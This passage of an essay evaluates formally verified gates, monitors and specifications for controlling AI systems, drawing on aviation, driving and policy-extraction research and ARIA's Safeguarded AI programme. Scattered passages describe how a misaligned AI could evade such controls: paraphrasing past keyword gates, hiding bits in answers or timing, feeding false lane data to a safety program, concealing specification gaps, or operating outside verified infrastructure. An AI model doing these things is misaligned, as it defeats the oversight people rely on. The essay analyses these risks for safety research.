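The model monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has begun. On the wet road, it detects none while the car accelerates, because only the braking differs from the model. After the first 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed has fallen by 0.3 m/s instead of the 0.5 m/s in the model, and the monitor raises the alarm. By then the car is 38.8 m from the obstacle and needs 66.0 m to stop, and the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing.

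The prediction monitor could prevent this crash only if its designers had allowed for brakes as weak as 3 m/s². It would then block the car from accelerating with less than 70.0 m clear, just as the braking rule does with *b* set to 3. So the designers still have to know how bad the road can get. Mitsch and Platzer say that no controller can guarantee safety if the real machine may depart from the model without limit.

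The checks are most useful when there is time to respond to a mismatch. A valve that jams in a half-full tank is harmless if the controller notices within a second and can shut off the supply. Brakes usually wear down over months, and frequent alarms would show engineers that the model needs revising. Jeannin and colleagues discussed a similar check for ACAS X that would replace the table's advice whenever that advice fell outside the proved regions. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) build such monitors into the machine code produced by their VeriPhy tool. They say this reduces the question of the machine's safety to how faithfully the model describes its physical surroundings. That narrows the question considerably, but it does not establish premise 4.

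### Diseases, societies and other things without a model

Trains, aircraft and computers behave predictably partly because people designed them to. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the largest risks from AI involve things for which no adequate model exists. For example, an AI might help someone create a new disease. To prove that an action could not have such a result, people would need precise rules for how living things behave and accurate measurements of their current state. Dickson thinks people have neither, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of formal rules.

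A proof that a DNA sequence made to order by a machine is harmless would have to cover everything the sequence might do in any organism it reached. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay points out that the same difficulty arises even with software, where everything is in principle knowable. Programmers can prove that a program resists attack, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown flaw in some database on the internet, they would need a model of every database it might contact.

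Steve Omohundro, who wrote the 2023 paper on provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, answered that we do know the laws that matter. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together seem to account for everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. Scientists have begun to write some of these in Lean, so computers can check proofs based on them.

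This may well be true of the basic laws, but it doesn't help much with a human body. Nobody can calculate what a virus will do from the equations of particle physics, because the calculation is far too large. Scientists rely on approximations that each suit one kind of problem, and they often find these by experiment. Another participant notes that someone who knew only the basic laws could not predict the different forms of ice under high pressure. Engineers cope by using large safety margins, which works for a bridge but has no obvious equivalent for a new pathogen.

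Omohundro also claimed that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that a system really has, which overstates the theorem. It guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if the statement is true in every situation those axioms allow. If the axioms allow a wet road on which the car wouldn't stop, there is no proof that it will stop, even if the actual road is dry. The theorem therefore ensures that proofs exist once we have a good enough description of the world, and Dickson's objection is that we don't have one.

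Omohundro's best answer is to aim first at the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AIs, using software without security holes and hardware that does not leak its keys. If the chips that run AIs had formally verified controls, people could limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether it can copy itself. This plan requires models of chips and programs, which have a good record, rather than a model of the human body. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AIs to reach human PhD level at proving theorems by 2026. That forecast has held up well, as recent proofs about kernels and compilers show, so producing the proofs is no longer the main obstacle to this plan.

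The narrower plan protects only the systems it covers. A critic in the same discussion imagined an AI that builds its own factories outside them, underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that AIs in hiding could be a huge problem. He hopes every AI will eventually run on a single proved infrastructure, and the period before that would be the most dangerous.

A gate could let the DNA machine make only sequences on a list that experts have approved. The proof would then be about comparing strings of letters, and the model would need to describe the machine but not the biology. Researchers would have to wait for approval of any new sequence, and the experts could still approve a dangerous one.

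## Whether the specification says what safety requires

Premise 5 is that a system that meets its specification is safe. This can be false because a rule is wrong, a rule is missing, or nobody yet knows how to write the harm as a rule. For example, a DNA synthesizer can print only the sequences on its approved list and still print something deadly if the list is wrong. People can fix wrong or missing rules once they notice them. Harms that nobody can state precisely are much harder to address, and several of the harms people fear most from AI seem to be of this kind.

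### A wrong rule at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's computers had delayed the braking because the aircraft did not yet meet their criteria for having landed.

The delay came from a sensible precaution. After a landing, panels called spoilers rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and the engines reverse their thrust. Either could cause a crash if it happened during flight, so the computers first had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground. They released both systems once each of the two main landing gears carried about 6.3 tonnes, enough to compress its shock absorbers. If the gears carried less than that, wheels spinning at the equivalent of 72 knots would still release at least the spoilers. The pilots could not override these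 conditions.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed why neither condition held. The crew had heard that another aircraft had met a sudden change of wind, so they approached faster than normal. At 149 knots the wings were still holding up 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took about 12.6 tonnes. The crew also put the right wheel down first, as Lufthansa's pilots did in a crosswind, and the left one followed nine seconds later. The tyres slid over 3 mm of water instead of spinning. The aircraft was still doing 72 knots when it left the runway.

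The designers of the braking program wanted the aircraft to brake once it was on the ground, and they specified that it should brake once its weight was on its wheels or the wheels were spinning. On most landings, an aircraft on the ground meets at least one of these conditions. A proof that the program met its specification would have been valid even when the aircraft was on the ground and met neither.

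The rule was one of several things that went wrong. Leyman calculated that if the rule had required only one main wheel and the nose wheel on the ground, as on the Airbus A330, the aircraft would have stopped at least 85 m before the end of the runway. But it would also have stopped in time if the crew had kept to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, or if the tyres had gripped. According to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, the official probable cause was the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. Leyman sees little point in singling out one cause, but criticises the rule's margin. The rule worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which left only 3 knots for gusts.

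Writing a rule formally can expose some faults before anyone proves anything. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into formal diagrams, and reports that this helps to identify ambiguities and gaps. Engineers can also try to prove that a rule achieves its purpose. Here they might have tried to prove that the spoilers rise within one second if a wheel is on the runway and the pilots want to brake. The attempt would have failed and pointed them to a landing on one wheel with sliding tyres. But this works only if somebody thinks to try that proof and the model includes tyres that slide.

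### Missing rules and rules that do nothing

A missing rule is harder to notice, because every rule that is present may be correct. The payment gate's specification has no rule about recipients, and checking its limit of 100 dollars would not reveal this, however thorough the check. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the queue may ever get stuck, and what should happen if the computer runs out of memory. If they forget one of these questions, the proof still succeeds for the others.

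AIs now write specifications too, and some of their rules have no effect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so a faithful translation would have been impossible to prove. The AI added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the translated claim covers no cases and Lean accepts a proof of it.

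A payment gate could have a similar rule, that every payment made on 30 February needs the owner's approval. Any gate satisfies this rule, because that date never occurs. The empty rule in the PocketFlow test had the same kind of fault.

Such faults seem to be common. In the arithmetic test, every specially trained translator made silent corrections, and those best at translating correct statements made the most. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In a study of Rust programs, AI-written specifications accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Asking a second AI to review the specification therefore brings back the kind of error rate that the proof was supposed to remove.

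Checking whether a rule's conditions can ever be met would catch both 30 February and the impossible *x*, but it would not find a rule that nobody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AIs could propose new rules, or look for cases where two candidate specifications disagree, so a person can decide which is right. This seems useful even with an untrusted AI, since a bad suggestion does no harm if a person rejects it. But an AI with bad aims could deliberately fail to report a gap it intends to use.

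### "Never help anyone spread a dangerous virus"

Most people would want an AI to obey this rule. To enforce it, a gate would need a precise test for each word:

- *Virus.* A program can compare a DNA sequence with the genomes of known viruses. An exact comparison misses a copy with one letter changed. A looser one may catch harmless vaccine strains and would still miss a virus unlike any known one. Many requests contain no sequence at all, only words.
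- *Dangerous.* This depends on the dose, the patient and how many people are already immune. "Kills more than one in a thousand of those infected" is precise, but nobody can evaluate it for a virus that has never infected anyone, because, as Dickson argued, biology has no model good enough.
- *Spread.* A nurse who gives a vaccine made from a live, weakened virus is spreading a virus in a sense. A courier who takes samples to a laboratory is not, unless the box breaks.
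- *Help.* Explaining how to sterilise glassware helps every biologist, including a murderous one. If "help" means making success more likely, the rule forbids most of biology teaching. If it means that the person would have failed otherwise, the gate has to determine what would have happened without the AI.
- *Anyone.* A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question. The gate must then answer both or refuse both, unless it has some other information about who is asking.
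- *Never.* The gate has to decide when the AI answers, but the outbreak may come years later. The rule therefore has to be about the answer, and nobody can say exactly which answers lead to outbreaks.

Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and of causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. People also disagree about whether anyone has been harmed in borderline cases, and more mathematics would not settle those disagreements.

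One option is to let a trained neural network define the difficult words. Nobody can write a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether it shows a dog, so the best definition available is a network trained on pictures of dogs. Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar option, a specification written in logic that uses neural networks to define certain human concepts. A network that recognises dangerous requests could well be better than no rule, but its weights would become part of the trusted base, and the controller would again be partly an AI overseer.

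A simple substitute may also stop tracking what people want once someone tries to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the gate blocks any answer that contains a term from a list of laboratory methods. That may work well on ordinary questions, where dangerous answers tend to use those terms, but an AI trying to get an answer past the gate can describe the same methods in other words.

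### Rules for one machine at a time

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, avoid many of these words by attaching rules to machines. They consider terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. Under what the paper calls provable contracts, the program that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the factory that sells the chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each act only when given a proof that the action meets that machine's specification. Secure hardware would check the proof first, and would erase its own keys if it detected tampering. Since the attackers need every stage to work, a good rule at any one stage could be enough to stop them.

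AIs would help people check the specifications for gaps, and further contracts would limit how anyone could change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

Rules are harder to write for some of these machines than for others. The paper proposes that the design program should release only designs that are "provably safe for humans", a phrase that raises the same difficulties as the word "dangerous". Omohundro later explained that they had meant a list of approved sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board for example, rather than an automatic judgement about which DNA is safe. This proposal is weaker than a proof of safety for humans, but much more credible.

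Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a different rule. A program would check whether any pairing of a protein encoded by a virus's genes with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody has to predict how ill a patient would become. The rule is deliberately too strict, and Ammann accepts that it would block some helpful gene therapies. She suggests allowing a suspicious sequence if scientists can make an antibody against it, but says this is beyond present capabilities.

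| Rule for the DNA machine | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Print nothing on a list of known pathogens | New or altered pathogens, and pieces that someone joins together later |
| Print only approved sequences | Mistaken approvals, and approved pieces that are dangerous once joined |
| Print nothing that could help a virus enter a human cell | Diseases of crops and livestock, and any error in the model of how proteins interact |

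The list of approved sequences looks like the best of these rules, partly because a mistaken approval affects only that sequence. None of the rules covers a DNA machine that lacks the gate, or stops an AI from telling someone where to find such a machine.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans" much as Omohundro answered about biology. They say people can start with computer security, where the rules are easy to write. But a system with these rules is safe only against the harms that somebody has listed.

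### Deception and persuasion

A rule for a DNA synthesis machine is possible because any dangerous sequence has to pass through the machine as a string of letters, which a program can compare with a list. A deceptive message is also a string of letters, but its harm depends on what the reader takes it to mean.

A gate could still enforce a narrow rule, such as that every figure in an agent's report must match the company's accounts. The agent could then no longer invent figures, but it could still mislead by choosing which ones to report. It might report that sales rose by 40% in March and omit that they fell by 60% in April. The designers could require figures for all twelve months, but the agent could mislead about something else. For example, an agent at a company that has never had a customer could truthfully report that no customer has ever complained.

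One could instead define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar rule, that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network, and the proof would no longer be independent of the AI.

Defining deception by its effect on the reader doesn't work much better. If a message is deceptive whenever it leaves someone with a false belief, then honest messages would often count as deceptive, because people misread them. The gate would also need a model of each reader.

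Harmful persuasion is even harder to specify, because good advisers change people's minds too. "You should sell the house this month" could be excellent advice or part of a swindle, depending on the owner's circumstances and why the AI wrote it. A gate that checks only the sentence has to treat both cases the same way, just as the delivery robot's gate does with the open doorway and the glass door.

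Ammann concedes that this approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. But he does have a way to limit the messages an AI could hide in its answers. Suppose an AI has to find the cheapest timetable for a railway, and must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If 1,000 timetables were equally cheap, its choice could carry about ten bits, and the designers would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

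In the discussion of Ammann's essay, someone asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough for a proof. A participant answered that the proposal in effect assumes people are safe from manipulation by messages below some number of bits. Nobody knows that number, and an AI could send extra bits by varying how long it takes to answer. The method may still work well for timetables, but it excludes most of what people now ask AIs to write, because essays, advice and conversation don't have a single correct answer.

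### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, guaranteed safe AI, is the most ambitious attempt to meet premise 5. The payment gate's rule is about actions. Their framework aims at rules about outcomes, and it has three parts:

- A *world model* describes what could happen as a result of each thing the AI might do.
- A *safety specification* defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
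- A *verifier* proves that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In a simple version, a gate would admit an output *a* only if

P_M(unacceptable outcome | a) ≤ ε for every M in 𝓜

Here 𝓜 is the set of world models that the designers cannot rule out, P_M is the probability according to a model M in that set, and ε is the risk people have agreed to accept. Suppose an AI proposes next week's schedule for a power grid. The world models cover the power stations, the lines, and the possible weather and demand. The specification might be that the chance of any hospital losing power is below one in a million. If the verifier can't establish this, the grid uses a more cautious schedule.

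People are the hardest thing to include in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without guessing how likely each action is, and proving the output safe in every case. For a self-driving car, the model could assume that a pedestrian might walk in any direction at up to 3 m/s. This works because the range of possible actions is narrow. If the model included everything people could do after reading an AI's message, almost no message could be proved safe.

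Errors in the world model add up over a long run, as a gate's errors do. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37%.

The paper ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 2, an AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for limited properties, including the payment gate and the braking rule. At level 7, the specification covers everything people might want in every situation. Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, but specifications get harder to write as the AI's work becomes more open-ended.

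Trying to reach the higher levels by learning the specification from human behaviour raises two problems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited supply, fit many different sets of preferences. The learned specification is also usually another network that nobody can interpret.

This approach requires a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, rather than a score it can always increase. An AI that only has to keep the risk of a power cut below one in a million gains nothing by lowering the risk further, which should reduce problems from Goodhart's law. Such a specification helps less if the AI has its own aims and treats it as an obstacle.

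### Whether a short list of prohibitions would be enough

Level 7 may not be necessary. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, has proposed that a fairly short list of prohibitions could be enough to keep humanity from extinction or a comparable disaster. *Safety first* discusses this idea, which Dalrymple named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It concerns features of a possible course of events, each with a value of zero or less, such as minus the number of people killed by machines. The hypothesis is that people could understand some set of such features, and that if all of them stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from such a disaster.

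Many of the proposed prohibitions concern boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Keeping AIs from crossing these boundaries would protect people from violence and pandemics, though not from cancer, which arises inside the body. But the prohibitions are meant to prevent catastrophe, not to do all the good an AI could do. Dalrymple likewise wrote in 2022, in a passage quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, that aligning an AI with everything good and beautiful is not the top-level problem.

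A critic quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite list of rules would ensure humanity's survival, and thinks an AI that only followed such a list could produce a dystopia. AIs that never touched anyone could still buy most of the farmland, or persuade people to hand over one decision after another. A rule against crossing the boundary of a person's mind might forbid such persuasion, but someone would then have to specify which messages cross it, which is again the problem of defining persuasion. The deontic feasibility hypothesis looks more plausible for pandemics and weapons than for a gradual loss of control.

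Others object to the whole framework. Ammann quotes Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship, does not believe its core claims, calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary.

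Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a system with a real guarantee would not need monitoring while it runs. This seems the weakest of the objections, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

Ammann replies that the specification only has to keep a system out of certain states, not capture everything that people value, which is a narrower aim than the critics suppose. The verifier may only have to prove that the fallback can still recover, rather than that the AI's plan is safe. The specification is also written out in full, so the public can read and debate it, whereas nobody can tell exactly how an AI trained on a written "constitution" will apply it. Most other approaches to AI safety also face a gap between what people intend and what they manage to write down.

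The point about recovery doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to specify which states are safe to recover to. Being able to read the rules is an advantage. The comparison with other approaches is less helpful than it seems, because an AI overseer can react to a manipulative message without anyone having defined "manipulative", though it isn't guaranteed to. Ammann recommends the framework for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well, not as a complete answer to the risks of AI. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds therefore disagree less about scope than the tone of their exchange suggests, but they still disagree about whether useful guarantees are achievable within that scope.

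### What became of ARIA's programme

The British agency ARIA has backed this line of work with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan dates from early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. As Ammann restates that plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme would demonstrate that the most advanced AIs could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AIs should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which are gates in the sense used here.

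The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had intended to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AIs for this work, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and more.

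Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks. A firewall's specification can be short, for example that only messages signed by an approved control room reach the pumps. That firewall would still let through a genuine message from the control room ordering the pumps to do something disastrous, so the pumps would need a separate rule against such orders.

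ARIA later turned the applications side of the programme towards cybersecurity as well. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. Those projects were meant to show that people could offer AI much more safely than through a general chatbot. ARIA says that rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that robust, guaranteed tools are most urgently needed in cybersecurity.

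Ammann took over as director, and the new thesis followed in May 2026. It attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, and may move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. It runs until the end of 2027. ARIA says it believes in the programme's vision as strongly as before.

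The thesis predicts that specifications will become the main thing people have to trust, so ARIA is funding ways to show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in them. It is also interested in how the people a specification affects could help decide which risks are acceptable, including when they disagree.

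## How much of a capable overseer's work a small program can do

Premise 6 is that the controller permits enough useful work for people to adopt it. Anyone making that decision will compare it with an AI overseer, which can assess, rightly or wrongly, almost anything an agent does. A small program can do some of the overseer's work exactly and some of it crudely, but it cannot do much of it at all.

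### The parts of the job

| What an AI overseer does | What a fixed rule can take over | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of spending and permissions | All of it | Nothing |
| Works out whether the user wanted an action | Checking that the user approved this recipient or folder | Requests that the agent has misunderstood |
| Reads a long plan | Checking each step, if the plan has a fixed format | Harm that results from a series of permitted steps |
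| Notices the unfamiliar | Refusing everything that is not on a list | Telling harmless novelties from dangerous ones |
| Judges content, such as a change to code | Checking its length, format and figures | Whether it is honest work or sabotage |

The last row is a large part of the job, since about a quarter of the runs in Tether's benchmarks needed such a judgement.

A program is more useful for deciding when to ask a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore's guidance on agents recommends human approval when decisions are high-stakes, actions are irreversible, behaviour is unusual, or user-set limits apply. A program can check the user's limits exactly. It can recognise many irreversible actions from a list of commands, and it can treat any payment above a set amount as high-stakes. Unusual behaviour is harder to detect because,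 although a rule can flag a payment ten times the normal size, someone has to choose in advance which quantities to watch.

### What caution costs

A gate that guarantees safety has to refuse every action it cannot show to be safe. If its model is crude, it will refuse many harmless actions too. Suppose the car's controller has the distance to each obstacle but not the positions of the lanes. It has to brake for every car parked at the roadside, because it cannot rule out that the parked car is straight ahead.

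Small refusal rates add up over a long task. If a gate refuses 1% of harmless actions, and the refusals are independent, about 63% of tasks with 100 such actions will have at least one refusal (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). After a refusal, a software agent can often find another way to finish the task, while a car that has stopped in traffic has fewer options.

*Synergistic Simplex* measures this drawback in a driving simulator. It builds on an older design in which a verified safety program uses LiDAR to detect obstacles and stops the car if the AI has missed one. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least kx + b, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Detection of small obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at short range, which limits how fast the car can travel and still be guaranteed to stop in time.

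The older program knows nothing about lanes. In the new design, the AI tells it where they are. The program then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. The researchers made the AI miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times in each of two situations:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle just outside the lane |
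|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Crashed every time | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| Older safety program | Never crashed, finished no routes | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Safety program that uses the AI's lanes | Never crashed, finished no routes | Finished 7 of 10 |

The researchers ended each run once the car had braked to a halt, so neither safety program finished a route with an obstacle in the lane. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a rate, and the 95% interval for 7 out of 10 is 35% to 93%. Still, the older program clearly made the car much less useful, since it ended nine out of ten trips because of an obstacle that was not in the way.

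In the new design, the safety program also reports which limits the AI's plan would break, and the AI can propose another plan before the car brakes. In a separate test of this feature, with a different simulator and driving AI, the car finished 29 of 39 routes. Trying again doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the new plan has to pass the same check, and the car brakes if it fails.

Using the AI's lanes does weaken it. The theorem now covers a missed obstacle only if the lanes are right. Let f₁ be the probability that wrong lanes lead the AI to a dangerous action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the safety program. If the AI gets the lanes wrong and also misses an obstacle, the probability of a dangerous action is

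- f₁ with the older safety program,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new one,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with the AI alone.

If f₁ is 20%, f₂ is 50% and f₃ is 40%, these come to 20%, 36% and 60%.

The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still, that the sensors work, and that the safety program's check never passes an unsafe action. Lane detection and obstacle detection must also be independent, but only in the weak sense that neither uses the other's output. In the main experiments, a single network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so a single flaw or patch of fog could cause errors in both.

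The extra finished routes come from putting the AI's lane detection back into the trusted base. The paper argues that a car that misjudges its lanes is dangerous anyway, so people already have to rely on lane detection, much as they rely on the brakes. That is reasonable for unintentional errors, but an AI with bad aims could report that the lane bends away from an obstacle straight ahead, and the safety program would then not brake for it.

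Other designs reduce the performance lost to caution without trusting the AI more. The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the AI after an emergency and retrains it during operation, so that the fallback controller should have to take over less often. Retraining can't weaken the guarantee if the theorem covers every possible AI. The design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relies on checks while the machine runs, so the fallback can be a controller that nobody has proved safe, even another neural network. This permits more capable fallbacks. In simulated groups of F-16s, the method provably prevents collisions even though the controllers sometimes give unsafe commands.

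A small program can also be cautious while interrupting fairly few harmless runs, if its rules suit the work. Tether, for example, interrupted harmless runs about half as often as the AI overseer did with its usual instructions.

### Turning a trained AI into a short program

A replacement program does the whole job itself, which avoids needless fallbacks. But engineers find such programs hard to write, so researchers have tried to extract them from trained AIs.

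Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turn an AI that plays a simple game into a decision tree, a set of branching questions about the state of the game that ends in a move. Copying the AI's recorded games is not enough, because the tree soon makes a small mistake and reaches positions that the AI never visited. So the tree plays, the AI supplies the move it would have made in each position, and the researchers train a new tree on all the positions collected so far. Each position *s* counts in proportion to

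V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the score the AI expects from that position, and Q(s, a) is the score it expects if it first makes move *a*. The difference is how much expected score the AI would lose by making the worst move. In the Atari game Pong, this is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle, so the tree learns most from the positions where the choice of move matters most. This produced a perfect Pong player with 769 nodes (questions and answers), while a method without these weights needed 7,967.

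In a simplified Pong, where the paddle plays against a wall, Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The first attempt failed because the paddle could waver and miss a ball that had started near the edge of the screen. The original AI did not have this fault. Adding one question to the tree fixed it, and the proof then took less than five seconds.

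*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extracts a program from an AI that drives a simulated racing car. A person supplies a template, here a standard control formula with blanks, and a search algorithm fills the blanks so that the program's commands resemble the AI's. The accelerator program is a few lines long and uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, look inside the network instead of imitating it. They train the smallest network they can find that solves a task perfectly, then study its internal activity. In a network that adds binary numbers, the activity falls into four tight clusters, which represent two bits: the digit to write down and the carry. The method then searches for short formulas that produce these bits. It recovers the addition taught at school, in which the digit is 1 if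 an odd number of the two inputs and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

| Task | Extracted program | The AI's result | The program's result | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | 21 points (perfect) | 21 points | At five positions, how far the inputs can change without changing the move |
| Simplified Pong | Tree with 31 nodes | 250 steps (perfect) | 250 steps | It never loses, after the repair |
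| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | Tree with 3 nodes | 200 points (perfect) | 200 points | The pole stays up for ten steps in an approximate model |
| Running with a simulated two-legged robot | Tree with 9,757 nodes | 4,189 points | 4,014 points | Nothing reported |
| Racing on two tracks | A few lines for each control | 54.3 and 109.7 seconds a lap | 61.6 and 158.9 seconds | Limits on the size and smoothness of the commands |
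| 62 small tasks with lists of numbers | Short Python programs | Solved all 62 | Solved 32 | The program for binary addition is always right |

The loss is small in the games but larger on the racetrack, where the program was 13% slower on one track and 45% slower on the other. But the program also finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the AI crashed, which seemed to be an advantage. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program coped better only because it drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with less reward for speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76% also finished one unfamiliar track and 69% finished another. All four that learned the harder track finished both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. The program's remaining advantage is mainly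 that people can prove things about it, but the limits they proved on the size of its commands were wider than those the simulator already imposed.

Michaud and colleagues' method failed on nearly half its tasks, partly because some networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers. A program counted as a solution only if it got every test example right, so tasks with less accurate programs were counted as unsolved.

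Later work has extended these methods, but mostly to other small problems. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) produces readable programs that assign jobs to factory machines. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow a large tree by hand. That matters less for safety if a computer can check a proof about the tree. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a large AI writes the weights of a small network directly, and a verifier checks the result. The largest problem had 16,496 states, and the largest network had two layers of 32 neurons.

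*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) tests the systems most like the AIs that people talk to. An AI wrote Python programs to replace attention heads, the parts of a language AI that determine which words it draws on at each point. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly an AI predicts text, by as little as 16%. But some of those heads did very little. In one of the three AIs tested this way, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The programs also only approximate the heads, and the rest of the network is unchanged, so the result is easier to understand but no easier to prove safe.

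None of the extracted controllers had to interpret raw images. The original AI played Atari Pong from pictures of the screen, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. The racing program received sensor readings. Somebody else had to turn the world into a few meaningful quantities, and that step often requires a neural network.

### Steering a rocket and recognising a face

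Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks. Instead, AIs would discover new algorithms and write them as programs with proofs, and people would run the programs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark supports this with the conjecture that the share of an AI's knowledge it can export as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and an AI near superintelligence could write down much more. Similarly, a scientist who finds a better way to fly a rocket to a space station writes a program to steer it, and others verify the program.

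*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the same example to show a limit. A physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not how they recognise their mother. The document also describes exporting a program as a way to reduce capabilities, because the program has only the abilities that the AI could write down.

Hayes and colleagues' results give Tegmark's conjecture slight support. Their programs matched the attention patterns of larger AIs better, averaging 69% similarity for GPT-2 and 74% and 79% for two bigger ones. But the comparison covers only three AIs, and a different AI wrote the programs, whereas the conjecture is about an AI that analyses itself. AIs have also become much better at writing formally verified code, though usually for tasks that come with a specification.

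The lack of a specification is probably a more serious obstacle than writing the code. A programmer can already write any face-recognition network in Python as a very long list of multiplications, and a more intelligent AI might find a much shorter program that does the same thing. But a face has no definition in terms of pixels, so there would still be no theorem of correctness to prove. Steering a rocket has a short specification, such as reaching the station at a low enough speed. Judging what a user meant, or noticing that something about a plan is odd, seems more like recognising a face.

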